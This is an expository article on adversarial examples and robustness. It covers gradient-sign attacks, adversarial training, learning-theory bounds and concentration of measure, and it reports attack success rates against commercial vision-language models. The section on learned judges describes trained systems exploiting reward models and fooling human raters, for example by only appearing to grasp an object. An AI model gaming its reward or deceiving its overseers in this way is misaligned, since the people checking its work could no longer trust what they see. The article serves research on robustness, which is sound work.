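# Can machine learning models be made robust to every adversarial perturbation, and must they learn the true concept to get there?

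## The argument and the terms it uses

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered so that a machine learning model gets it wrong, although the correct answer is clear. The best-known one, reprinted in surveys such as *Adversarial Examples* (2018), is an altered photograph of a panda from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labeled the original photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy then changed the pixel values, each by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, so that a person sees no difference between the two pictures. The same network labeled the altered picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

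The added pattern looks like static, but it comes from a calculation. A network learns by working out its gradient, meaning how much its error would rise or fall if each of its internal weights moved a little. The same calculation works on the pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues pushed every pixel value by the same small amount $\epsilon$, in whichever direction raised the error:

$$\eta = \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

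Here $\eta$ is the perturbation, $x$ the image, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the network's weights and $J$ the error that training is meant to reduce. Each pixel changes only slightly, but the effects add up. In a simple linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, this perturbation moves the output by $\epsilon m n$, which grows with the number of inputs while the change to each input stays at $\epsilon$. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs.

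Current systems still have the weakness. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) changed pixel values by at most 16 parts in 255 to try to make commercial models describe a different, chosen picture. They prepared the images without querying any of the three models they tested. By their main measure, they succeeded on 93 of 100 image pairs with GPT-5, 81 with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 64 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. That measure is lenient because it requires only moderate similarity between descriptions. When the description had to match all three keywords of the target picture, the figures were 19, 16 and 10.

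Research on such attacks began with spam filters. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, date it to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes to an email's wording could get it past a linear filter while keeping it readable. In 2013 Biggio and colleagues published similar attacks on a wider range of classifiers, and Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found them in deep networks for image recognition. Szegedy and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples" and made near-perfect copies of assorted photographs, all of which AlexNet classified as ostriches. They also tried mixing adversarial examples into the training data as a defense, but their method of finding the examples was too slow for wide use. The quick formula above made this defense practical in 2014.

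### What robustness means

A claim that a model is robust must specify what the attacker may do. Biggio and Roli call this description the threat model and define it by the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. A spammer wants to get one kind of message through, while a saboteur may accept errors of any kind. Knowledge ranges from full access to the model's weights to seeing only its answers, though Biggio and Roli point out that even an attacker who sees only the answers knows what task the system performs and can guess roughly which features it uses.

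If an attacker can change only the inputs, the attacker's capability is defined by the perturbation set, which contains every altered input the attacker may produce from a given input. For the panda image, this set contains every image in which each pixel value differs from the original by at most $\epsilon$. Other sets contain rotated pictures, or pictures with a sticker in the scene. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) object that research has focused too heavily on sets of tiny changes. Someone writing a malicious program has no reason to keep it close to a harmless one, as long as it still does its damage and the detector misses it.

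The main defense is adversarial training, which means training a model on the worst altered inputs that can be found within a chosen perturbation set. Madry and colleagues gave it its usual mathematical form in 2017:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{x' \in B(x)} L(\theta, x', y) \Big]$$

For an input $x$ with correct label $y$, the inner part of the formula gives the highest loss $L$ over all altered versions $x'$ in the perturbation set $B(x)$. The loss measures how wrong the model is. The outer part gives the weights $\theta$ that make this worst-case loss, averaged over the data, as low as possible.

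Trainers rarely know the true maximum for a large network, so they use the worst input their search finds. Even a crude search works much better than random sampling. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues tested a network that misclassified 89.4% of the adversarial examples they made against it. Adversarial training lowered the error rate to 17.9%, while training on random noise of the same size left it at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the type of noise. When the adversarially trained network misclassified an example, its average confidence in the wrong answer was still 81.4%.

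The formula also holds the label $y$ fixed while the input changes. Goodfellow and colleagues compare this to a labeler who copies labels from nearby points. Copying is harmless if the set is small enough that the correct answer never changes inside it. With a larger set, adversarial training can teach a model to keep its answer even when the correct one changes.

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model gets right even after the strongest attack tried within a stated perturbation set. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), a research agenda from Adam Gleave's safety nonprofit FAR.AI, gives a typical example: DiffPure, then among the best defenses, had 74% accuracy on clean images from the ImageNet collection and 43% under perturbations of size 4/255. Unlike the first figure, the second is provisional, because a better attack could lower it but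 not raise it. It also doesn't measure how the model would do on other kinds of changes, such as rotated images.

Spam filtering is the standard example of reactive security, in which defenders fix a weakness only after an attack has exploited it. Filters learned to spot suspicious words, so spammers misspelled them and padded their messages with innocent ones. According to Biggio and Roli, spammers moved the text into attached images in 2005. Defenders responded with signatures of known spam images and software that reads text in images. Spammers then added noise to the images, and defenders trained new classifiers on visual features.

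Biggio and Roli recommend that designers be proactive by simulating attacks on their own system and fixing the weaknesses they find before release. This is good practice, but it covers only the attacks that the designer thinks of. In the argument below, proactive robustness means something more demanding. The model must resist attacks before anyone has seen them, including unforeseen attacks, which are attacks of a kind not used in training.

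### The four steps

Many people who have looked at this record conclude that a model could have such resistance only if it had learned what its labels really mean. Spelled out, the reasoning goes like this:

1. The possible perturbations are too many to train on.
2. Search can find any gap that training leaves.
3. So only a model that is right everywhere is safe.
4. Being right everywhere amounts to having the true concept.

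It sounds like a deduction, but the steps are of different kinds.

Step 1 is correct that no training run can include every image in even a small perturbation set. But no training run includes every ordinary photograph either, and classifiers can still handle new ones. Step 1 therefore also depends on the assumption that resistance to the perturbations used in training doesn't carry over to the rest. Whether it carries over is an empirical question, and the answer may well differ between new perturbations from the same set and new kinds of attack.

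Step 2 is mostly empirical, and the early evidence for it is strong. For every network and sample they studied, Szegedy and colleagues found a misclassified image very close to the original. They would seldom have found these images by chance. On MNIST, a network still classified about half the digits correctly under random noise that made them hardly readable, while perturbations about a sixteenth as large, found by optimization, reduced accuracy to zero. The researchers suggested that the errors have an extremely low probability yet lie near virtually every test case, as the rational numbers lie near every real number, but they admitted that they did not understand this well.

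An attacker does not always need access to the model, either. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks on separate halves of the MNIST training data. Images they made to fool the first network, with the distortion somewhat enlarged, fooled the second 43% of the time, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same strength. But these experiments do not show that an attacker can find "any gap". A search takes computing time, and sometimes queries that the defender can count and limit, so an attacker may miss gaps that exist.

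Step 3 rests on an unstated engineering judgment, which depends on the threat model and on what counts as safe. An attacker who can reach only the perturbation sets around real inputs can't exploit errors elsewhere, so a model facing that attacker doesn't need to be "right everywhere". A system that makes errors might also still be safe, for instance because it passes odd inputs to a person.

Whether step 4 holds depends on what "concept" means. Learning theorists use "target concept" for the rule that gives the correct label for every possible input, and "exact learning" for finding a rule that agrees with it on all of them. In that sense, step 4 is true by definition, but it implies little about how the model works, since two programs can agree on every input and work in entirely different ways. If "concept" means something closer to a person's grasp of what makes an animal a panda, the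 step needs a further argument connecting the model's answers to how it arrives at them. If the model has to be right only on inputs the attacker can reach, the relevant standard is the weaker one of exact-in-the-ball robustness, which requires agreement with the target concept on all of those inputs.

Talk of concepts goes back at least to Goodfellow and colleagues, who wrote that modern classifiers "are not learning the true underlying concepts" and compared them to a Potemkin village, a façade that holds up only on naturally occurring data. They infer from a model's adversarial errors that it lacks the concept, which is equivalent to saying that a model with the concept would not make these errors. Step 4 needs the converse, that a model without such errors must have the concept, but this does not follow from their claim.

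The same paper gives a reason for doubt. A deep network, unlike a shallow linear model, can represent a function that stays constant near each training point and still gives different points different labels. Such a function would resist small perturbations of those points, whatever it did between them.

### The worry about learned judges

AI safety researchers care about adversarial robustness mainly because many methods for training AI systems use a second model to score the system's outputs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a system's outputs, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the main system is then trained to get high scores from the reward model. The reward model may be right about nearly every output in ordinary use. But if it scores some bad outputs higher than good ones, training the main system for high scores will tend to find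 those bad outputs. For this reason, Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that learned reward functions need adversarial robustness.

FAR.AI's agenda starts from this worry. It rates training methods by how able the main system is to exploit its helper models and how much it would gain by doing so. It rates training on a learned reward as high risk, because fooling the reward model is one way to earn reward. It rates imitating human demonstrations as low to medium risk, because the system would gain little from deception. These ratings are subjective, but some observations support them. Reward models for language have given high scores to gibberish, which is why developers add a penalty for straying too far from the system's original behavior. Greater skill does not reliably prevent exploitation, since Go programs far stronger than any human lose to opponents trained to exploit them.

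The agenda also gives one group's guesses, from early 2023, at the odds that the problem will be solved, meaning only that nobody can in practice exploit AI systems to catastrophic effect. The group put 20% on a solution before transformative AI (AI that changes the world on a very large scale), 45% on one afterwards and 35% on none.

A learned judge is a harder case than an image classifier, because the min-max formula needs a perturbation set and labels for the perturbed inputs, and both are missing. The main system can do more than make small changes to a known input, so nobody can write down the perturbation set. Its outputs may also lie far from anything people have labeled, so trainers cannot copy labels from nearby examples. They would have to ask people about strange cases one at a time, which is slow, and trust that people judge them well.

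Some alignment researchers think the worry about fragile judges is overblown. When the main system finds an output that the judge rates too highly, people can rate that output themselves, and developers can retrain the judge on those ratings to correct the error. The system may then find another such output, and the process repeats. These researchers see the main drawback as the expense of collecting human ratings more often than a sturdier judge would require. They consider this a data efficiency problem, which ordinary engineering and commercial pressure will improve anyway.

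Researchers on the other side accept much of this for plain reinforcement learning from human feedback. They say that, at worst, training moves from one exploit to the next and produces a system that is useless but probably not very dangerous. They add that training could require an enormous amount of data if the number of ratings needed grows exponentially with a fragile judge, rather than linearly as with a robust one. A more serious problem is that the repair depends on a person noticing the mistake. The FAR.AI agenda describes a case where training produced a system that only appeared to human raters to have grasped an object. When the work is too complex for people to check, they can't rate it reliably, and the reply becomes much weaker.

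## Why training examples cannot cover every perturbation

A small color image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, because every pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. Suppose an attacker may move each number up or down by at most 8 of the 255 steps in an image file, a common limit in experiments. Each number then has 17 possible values, counting the original one, so the perturbation set of this one image holds about

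$$17^{3072} \approx 10^{3780}$$

images (slightly fewer if some pixels are almost black or white). A computer that had checked a billion billion images every second since the Big Bang would have got through fewer than $10^{36}$ of them by now. A stricter limit doesn't help much. If each number may move by only one step, there are still about $10^{1466}$ versions.

Short texts have fewer possible perturbations, but still far too many to cover. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from a vocabulary of perhaps 50,000. An attacker who can add any 20 tokens to a request has about $10^{94}$ ways to do it. An attacker who can only replace three tokens in a 20-token message still has about $1.4 \times 10^{17}$. Many of those replacements also change the right answer, so a trainer can't simply copy the original message's label.

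Nobody can train on all of these altered images, so step 1 of the argument is correct. But counting them treats each one as a separate case, even though a model that is right about one input is usually right about inputs very close to it. A fairer question is how many training examples are needed for their neighborhoods to cover the region the attacker can reach.

### Covering the space around the data

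Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, answered that question for data that lie on a surface. Photographs are a tiny fraction of all possible pixel grids, most of which look like static. They therefore represent each class as a smooth surface with $k$ dimensions inside a space with $d$ dimensions, one for each input value. A sheet of paper in a room, for example, has $k = 2$ and $d = 3$. Their attacker can move any point on the surface by at most $\epsilon$ in any direction. To resist this attacker, a model must correctly classify every point in a tube of radius $\epsilon$ around the surface, and this tube has $d$ dimensions even though the surface has only $k$.

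The theorem is easiest to state for a flat patch with sides of length $s$ and a tube of radius 1. If each training example protects a ball of radius 1, the number $n$ of balls needed to cover the tube satisfies

$$n \;\ge\; \frac{\Gamma\!\left(\frac{d}{2}+1\right)}{\pi^{k/2}\,\Gamma\!\left(\frac{d-k}{2}+1\right)}\; s^k$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The proof divides the volume of the tube by the volume of one ball. It generously assumes that the balls never overlap, so the real number is higher.

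For a patch with sides of length 1 in a space of 3,072 dimensions, the formula gives at least 489 balls when $k = 2$, about $2.8 \times 10^{13}$ when $k = 10$ and about $7.6 \times 10^{26}$ when $k = 20$. The bound grows exponentially with $k$, the dimension of the data, but only polynomially with $d$, the number of input values. Doubling $d$ at $k = 10$ multiplies the bound by about 32. The number of balls needed to cover only the patch, without the tube, doesn't depend on $d$. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell suggest that this difference is why deep learning does well on ordinary data but is brittle just off the surface.

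A similar result holds for curved surfaces. With a fixed training set, the share of the tube that the balls cover shrinks to zero as $d - k$ grows. The result assumes Euclidean distance, a surface of finite size, and a tube thin enough not to overlap itself where the surface bends.

The theorem's most important assumption is that the learner is right inside the balls around its training examples and may do anything outside them. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell model adversarial training this way, but they note that other learners do better, such as the nearest-neighbor classifier, which gives any input the label of the closest training example.

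Suppose two parallel flat patches, one for each class, are a distance of 2 apart. An attacked input lies at height $\epsilon$ above its own patch, so it is at least $2 - \epsilon$ from the other. A nearest-neighbor classifier labels it correctly if any example of the correct class is closer than $2 - \epsilon$. The ball-based learner is guaranteed to be correct only if an example lies within 1. By Pythagoras, the nearest-neighbor classifier allows gaps of up to $2\sqrt{1-\epsilon}$ between a point on the patch and the closest example, while the ball-based learner allows only $\sqrt{1-\epsilon^2}$. The number of examples needed to fill a $k$-dimensional patch grows as the $k$th power of the inverse of the allowed gap, so the ball-based learner needs at least $2^{k/2}$ times as many, which is 1,024 times as many when $k = 20$.

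Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also tested real networks on two such patches with $k = 2$. They adversarially trained the networks on a grid of 450 points, using perturbations of size 1. They could still easily find smaller perturbations that fooled the networks, and this got easier as they added dimensions. Training on grids of 1,682 and 6,498 points helped, but the networks never became as robust as a nearest-neighbor classifier that used 450 points and made no errors.

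This doesn't make nearest neighbors a practical defense. On MNIST, the method kept 78% accuracy on perturbations that reduced an adversarially trained network's accuracy to zero. But those perturbations were larger than the ones the network had trained on, and the attack targeted networks. An attack designed for nearest neighbors fooled that method and did not harm the adversarially trained network. The experiments show that the number of examples a learner needs depends heavily on how it classifies the points between them.

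### Extra data for a single perturbation

Robustness can require more training data even when the data is very simple. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues proved this in 2018, in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, for two classes that are each a round cloud of points in $d$ dimensions, one centered at a vector $\theta$ and the other at $-\theta$. Each coordinate of $\theta$ has a size of about 1, and the noise in each coordinate is much larger, about a constant times $d^{1/4}$. One labeled example is still enough to classify 99% of unperturbed inputs correctly. The learner uses the example as the weights of a linear classifier, with the signs flipped if it came from the second class.

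If an attacker can change every coordinate by up to $\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is at most 1/4, then $\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}$ examples are enough for 99% robust accuracy, up to a constant factor. With fewer than about $\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}/\log d$ examples, any algorithm's expected robust error is close to one half, which is no better than giving every input the same answer.

After training on one example, each weight is a true value of about 1 plus noise of about $d^{1/4}$. On an ordinary input, this noise largely cancels across the $d$ coordinates. But an attacker can align every change with the noisy weights, which shifts the score by about $\epsilon \cdot d \cdot d^{1/4}$, while the true signal contributes only about $d$. Averaging $n$ examples divides the noise by $\sqrt{n}$, so the signal exceeds the attacker's shift once $n$ passes roughly $\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}$.

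For 3,072 inputs, $\sqrt{d}$ is about 55, so robust learning needs many more examples, but nowhere near $10^{3780}$. The increase doesn't come from the number of perturbations, because the lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues still holds if the attacker has only one perturbation for each class and adds it to every input.

The number of examples needed also depends on the data. In a second model, every input value is either $+1$ or $-1$ and is slightly more likely than not to match the pattern of its class. Linear classifiers again need many examples to be robust. A classifier that first rounds each value to $+1$ or $-1$ needs only one example to resist an infinite set of perturbations, because rounding erases every change smaller than 1. Digits in MNIST are nearly black and white, and Schmidt and colleagues found that a rounding step alone made networks nearly as robust to moderate perturbations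 as the best then known for that dataset.

### Why a large number proves little

Learners can generalize over a set of any size, as a linear classifier shows. Suppose it must identify which half of a picture is brighter, with brightness running from 0 to 1. It subtracts the average of the right half from the average of the left half to get a score, and outputs "left" if the score is positive. An attacker who may change each value by up to 8/255, or about 0.031, can lower the score by at most 0.063, by darkening the left half and brightening the right. If a picture scores 0.2, all $10^{3780}$ altered versions are therefore classified correctly, though none of them were in the training data. The same holds for the infinitely many versions that exist if pixel values can be fractions.

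In general, for a linear classifier with weights $w$ and offset $b$, an input $x$ with label $y = \pm 1$ and changes $\eta$ of at most $\epsilon$ per value, the worst case is

$$\min_{\eta}\; y\,\big(w\cdot(x+\eta)+b\big) \;=\; y\,(w\cdot x+b)\;-\;\epsilon\sum_i |w_i|$$

If the right-hand side is positive, no perturbation in the set can change the answer. The first term is the margin, which measures how far the input is on the correct side. The second is the quantity $\epsilon m n$ that Goodfellow and colleagues used to explain why linear models fail. The same argument proves that a linear model is safe when the margin is large enough.

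A trainer can choose weights with a large worst-case margin on the training data without producing any altered images. The margin must also hold on new images, which is an ordinary statistical problem that a wide margin makes easier. According to Schmidt and colleagues, a wide margin can keep the number of examples needed from growing with the number of input values per image.

The example shows that a model can resist perturbations even when there are too many to list. It doesn't solve image recognition, because nobody knows a linear rule that separates pandas from gibbons with a comfortable margin.

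### Known perturbation sets of any size

*VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) proves a much more general result. It concerns constant-in-the-ball robustness, which requires a model to assign the original input's correct label to every input the attacker can reach.

The result depends on the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a class of rules is. A class "shatters" a set of inputs if, for every possible way to label them yes or no, it contains a rule that produces that labeling. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the class can shatter. For example, a threshold rule on a number line labels everything up to some threshold yes and everything beyond it no. Such rules can label any single point either way, but none can label the left of two points no and the right one yes, so their VC dimension is 1.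 Straight lines in a plane have VC dimension 3. A class is learnable in the ordinary sense, from random labeled examples, exactly when its VC dimension is finite.

Montasser and colleagues showed that every such class is also robustly learnable, whatever the perturbation set, as long as the learner knows the set. If some rule in the class is perfectly robust, then to reach a robust error of at most $\alpha$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, a learner needs at most

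$$2^{O(v)}\,\frac{1}{\alpha}\log\frac{1}{\alpha} \;+\; O\!\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}\log\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

examples, where $v$ is the VC dimension. The size of the perturbation set appears nowhere in the formula. If no rule in the class is perfectly robust, a similar bound applies to doing almost as well as the best one.

The proof turns an infinite problem into a finite one:

1. From the $m$ training examples, the learner forms every small subset of a fixed size and finds a rule that is robustly right on each. This gives a finite list of rules.
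2. It then adds every possible perturbation of every training example to the data, even if there are infinitely many.
3. If all the rules on the list treat two perturbed inputs alike, the learner needs to keep only one of them. Since the list is finite, only finitely many distinct inputs remain.
4. A standard method called boosting combines rules from the list until more than half of them are right on each remaining input, and therefore on every perturbation.
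5. A small number of the original examples determines the whole vote, so the vote can't have merely memorized the data. This lets Montasser and colleagues extend the guarantee to new inputs.

The final majority vote may not belong to the original class, and sometimes a learner must go outside the class to succeed. Montasser and colleagues constructed a class of VC dimension 1 in which every learner restricted to the class fails, however much data it has. Roughly, each rule in the class is right about the ordinary inputs but wrong about some perturbations of them. Checking a rule near the training examples doesn't reveal its errors elsewhere. However, no two rules make the same error, so a majority vote among any three of them is always correct. Adversarial training in its usual form could fail in the same way, because it looks for the best rule within one class, such as the networks of a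 given design.

A larger set of perturbations makes learning easier in the extreme case where the attacker can turn any input into any other. No rule can then beat one that always gives the same answer, and a single example is enough to determine which answer to give. But the learner is only guaranteed to match the best available rule, which in this case is useless because it ignores the input.

The bound can be exponential in the VC dimension, which is large for big networks, though it grows only polynomially for linear classifiers and many other natural classes. The 2019 method is also impractical because it needs a procedure that finds perfectly robust rules for small sets of examples. *Reducing Adversarially Robust Learning to Non-Robust PAC Learning* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2020) replaces that procedure with repeated calls to any ordinary learner. The number of calls grows with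 the square of the logarithm of the number of perturbations, and the paper proves that it must grow at least with the logarithm. The natural logarithm of $17^{3072}$ is only about 8,700. However, Montasser and colleagues cite evidence that some tasks are easy to learn ordinarily but computationally intractable to learn robustly.

Blum, Montasser and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting Barely Robust Learners*, found that a learner can also combine barely robust models into a much more robust one. Suppose it can produce models that are accurate but robust on only 10% of the inputs, and can do this again on whatever inputs remain. About 30 rounds are enough to build a combined model that is robust on 90%. But each model must resist perturbations twice as large as those the combined model will face. Models that resist only perturbations of the final size are not always enough, even if they are robust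 on half the data.

### When the learner does not know the set

In the 2020 paper, Montasser and colleagues also considered a learner that has no description of the perturbation set, only a tool that takes a model and an example and either confirms that the model resists every attack on that example or returns a perturbation that works. Adversarial training is similar in practice, except that real attack searches can miss things. An ordinary learner can need as many calls to the tool as there are perturbations, even if the class has VC dimension 1, because it has to discover the perturbations one at a time.

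The solution is a learner that makes at most a fixed number of mistakes on any sequence of examples, even one chosen by an opponent. Each successful attack counts as a mistake, so only that many attacks can succeed. Such learners exist for rules of the form "yes if any of these features is present", but not for thresholds on a continuous line, because an opponent can always place the next example in the interval where the correct label is still uncertain.

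In *Adversarially Robust Learning with Uncertain Perturbation Sets* (2023), Lechner, Pathak and Urner showed that robust learning can be impossible without such a tool. Their simplest proof uses three inputs, A, B and C. A quarter of the data is A, labeled yes, and the rest is C, labeled no. B never occurs naturally. In one possible world the attacker can turn only A into B, and in another the attacker can turn both A and C into B.

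A model must classify B as yes or no. If it answers yes, it is perfect in the first world but fails on every C in the second, for a robust error of 75%. If it answers no, its error is 25% in both worlds, which is the best possible result in the second but not in the first. The training data are the same in both worlds, so the learner cannot determine which answer to choose from any number of examples. In this example, no perturbation set has more than two members.

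The problem remains even if a perfectly robust rule always exists. For example, half of the data might lie at $-3$ on a number line, labeled yes, and half at $3$, labeled no. If the attacker can move points on the left by 4 and points on the right by 1, a threshold between 1 and 2 is perfect. If the distances are swapped, a threshold between $-2$ and $-1$ is perfect. But the point 0 should get a yes in the first case and a no in the second, so whatever the model answers there, the attacker can make it wrong on half the data in one of the two cases.

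Not knowing the perturbation set is therefore a bigger obstacle than the set's size. Even an infinite set may require only a modest number of examples if the trainer knows it, but a trainer who must choose between two tiny sets can fail no matter how many examples they have. Someone training a learned judge has no perturbation set to work from, so their problem is at least as hard.

Partial knowledge of the perturbation sets helps a great deal. A learner that knows the sets are balls, but not how large they are, can look for the largest radius at which some rule in its class is still perfect on the training data. If a perfectly robust rule exists for the true radius, the radius the learner finds will be at least as large, so the model is protected. Lechner and colleagues proved that this works for any class of finite VC dimension and any family of candidate sets that can be ranked from weaker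 to stronger. The theorem does not cover the number-line example because neither attacker there is stronger overall. It does not cover the example with A, B and C because the second world has no perfect rule.

If the learner has a tool that reliably finds attacks, it can learn in such a ranked family even when no rule is perfect. It can also handle several families at once, such as balls under different distance measures, if some rule is perfect for the true set. It trains one candidate model per family and uses the tool to choose among them. The learner can't always avoid this choice, because the most robust boundary under one distance measure can be a poor one under another, as Khoury and Hadfield-Menell proved. Even with the tool, the learner can fail if the attacker's two reaches on the number line can take any values, because the gap where a threshold is safe can then be arbitrarily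 narrow, and no fixed number of attacks will locate it.

One of these results covers every perturbation set at once and requires no attack tool. The model must be allowed to abstain, and abstaining counts as an error only on unaltered inputs. The learner keeps all the rules that fit the training data and answers only where they agree. On the number line, it would answer yes up to $-3$, no from $3$ onward, and abstain in between. Lechner and colleagues proved that this works if a perfectly robust rule exists in the class and the region of disagreement shrinks quickly enough as the training data grow. An attacker can still make such a model abstain, which may be harmless in a spam filter if a person reviews the undecided messages, but dangerous in a self-driving car.

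## Why a very small error rate still leaves errors close by

In many high-dimensional spaces, a model that errs on only one input in a hundred, or even one in ten million, still has errors close enough to typical inputs for an attacker to reach with small changes. This is because nearly every point in such a space lies close to any set that isn't extremely small, including the set of the model's mistakes. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure, where "measure" means the share of the space that a set takes up. Vitali Milman developed the idea in the early 1970s from earlier work by Paul Lévy.

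On an ordinary globe, a polar cap with 1% of the surface begins at a latitude of about 79 degrees, so most places are far from it. On a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions, the squares of a point's coordinates must add up to 1, so each coordinate, including height above the equator, is typically only about $1/\sqrt{500}$, or 0.045, in size. About 95% of the surface therefore lies within 5 degrees of the equator, and a polar cap with 1% of the surface begins at a latitude of only 6 degrees. A typical point is about a tenth of the radius away from that cap.

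A model's errors need not form a cap, but any other shape is worse for the defender. The isoperimetric inequality for the sphere implies that, among all sets with the same share of the surface, a cap has the fewest points close to it. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, give a formula for sets that cover at least half of an $n$-dimensional sphere. The share of the sphere within a distance $\epsilon$ of such a set is at least

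$$1-\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}}\;e^{-(n-1)\epsilon^2/2}$$

With $n = 500$, that is about 95% of points for a distance of 0.1, and all but 3 in 100,000 for a distance of 0.2.

### Two concentric spheres

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, better known by its earlier title, *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) tested what this means for trained networks. The networks had to tell whether a point in 500 dimensions lay on a sphere of radius 1 or on one of radius 1.3 with the same center. The correct rule is to measure the point's distance from the center, so the right answer is always known.

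A network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million different points, made no errors on 10 million random points from each sphere. Each search for errors then started from a random point and moved it in small steps that raised the network's loss. After each step, the point was rescaled to keep it on its own sphere, so its correct label never changed. On the inner sphere, the search found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting points. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

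The errors are extremely rare but not isolated. Gilmer and colleagues plotted flat slices through the center of the spheres. The network's boundary was almost perfect in a slice along two random directions. In a slice along two directions that the search had found, the network misclassified the whole circle where the slice met the outer sphere. When they repeated the training in lower dimensions, the search found no errors below 100 dimensions, though that doesn't prove there are none.

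Their theorem links the two quantities. Let $p$ be a model's accuracy on the inner sphere, at least one half, and $d(E)$ the average distance from a random point on that sphere to the nearest error. Then, for any model whatsoever,

$$d(E) \;\le\; O\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{n}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point on a standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the mean, with a share $p$ of the area to its left. The $O$ omits a constant factor, but the fraction alone closely matches the measured distances to actual caps. For 99% accuracy, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is 2.33, and dividing by $\sqrt{500} \approx 22.4$ gives 0.104. Lowering the error rate from one in a hundred to one in a million only about doubles the distance, to 0.21.

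The network with no observed errors probably errs on fewer than 3 in 10 million points of the inner sphere. An error rate that low would allow an average distance to the nearest error of at least 0.22, so the network's actual average of 0.18 is not far from the best possible. Gilmer and colleagues also trained 60 networks of three designs, the largest with 29 million weights. Whenever a network's error rate was high enough to measure, its errors were about as far away as the theorem allows. Rearranging those errors would barely have made the networks more robust, so improving robustness required improving accuracy.

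Perfect accuracy is possible on this task. One of the designs squares its hidden values and adds them up, so its boundary is an ellipsoid,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{500} \alpha_i z_i^2 = 1$$

where the $z_i$ are the input's coordinates after a rotation. The network is right about every point on both spheres exactly when every $\alpha_i$ lies between $1/1.3^2 \approx 0.59$ and 1. Trained on 50 million points, it met this condition and had no adversarial examples at all.

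Trained on only one million points, the network got most of the coefficients wrong, yet random testing again found no errors. (The paper gives two versions of the result: 325 wrong coefficients with an estimated error rate of $10^{-20}$, and 394 with $10^{-11}$.) On a typical point, coefficients that are too high and too low average out. An attacker can choose a point where they don't, for example by putting most of its length along a coordinate whose coefficient is too high. When the researchers started the network from correct coefficients and trained it further, its average loss fell, but adversarial examples appeared within about 1,000 steps, because training rewarded confidence on typical points without accounting for the worst ones.

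So even an error rate far too low to measure is weak evidence that a model has learned the rule. Gilmer and colleagues calculate that, in 2,000 dimensions, a model could ignore 62% of the coordinates and still err only about once in $10^{14}$ points.

### Strings of bits

The same thing happens when inputs are equally likely strings of $n$ bits and an attacker may flip some of the bits. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) proves that if a model errs on 1% of the strings, an attacker can raise its error rate to 50% by flipping about $1.17\sqrt{n}$ bits in each string, and to 99% by flipping about $2.34\sqrt{n}$. These constants hold for large $n$, and slightly higher ones hold for every $n$.

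The best case for the defender is again a compact set of errors, such as all strings with unusually many ones. A random string has $n/2$ ones on average, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{n}/2$, so the 1% of strings with the most ones have at least about $n/2 + 1.16\sqrt{n}$ of them. Half of all strings have at least $n/2$ ones, so an attacker can push them into the error set by turning about $1.16\sqrt{n}$ zeros into ones. That is about 117 flips, or 1.2% of the string, for 10,000 bits, and 0.12% of the string for a million bits.

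Both theorems count a perturbed input as an error only if the model's answer is wrong for that perturbed input, which is the standard of exact-in-the-ball robustness. A model with no errors escapes them. It also escapes the limit in Dohmatob's *Generalized No Free Lunch Theorem for Adversarial Robustness* (2019), which rests on other assumptions about the data but again applies only to imperfect models. Two related theorems apply even to perfect models, because they count any change of answer:

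- Shafahi and colleagues proved that if a class of images is spread widely enough over the cube of all possible images, almost every image in it is either misclassified or close to one that the model puts in another class.
- Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, proved a similar limit for images produced by a smooth function from random numbers with a bell-curve distribution.

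A change of answer is sometimes correct, though. If two classes together fill the space, some images must lie near the true border between them, and a perfect model should change its answer when a perturbation crosses that border.

### Whether images are concentrated

All of these theorems assume a particular kind of data, and photographs are not spread evenly over a sphere or a cube. Diochnos and colleagues acknowledge that the provable bounds do not cover image distributions. *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) argues that although most of a high-dimensional region's volume lies near its boundary, this doesn't explain why small changes fool a model if natural images all sit near the center.

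Having many pixels is not enough to make data concentrated. Shafahi and colleagues enlarged the MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. They proved that the best achievable robustness, relative to the size of the image, stays the same however large the blocks are. Ordinarily trained networks became much easier to fool on the enlarged digits, but that weakness therefore came from the training. The variety of the images seems to matter more. CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten classes, has about as many input values as digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels, but networks trained on it were far easier to fool, even after adversarial training.

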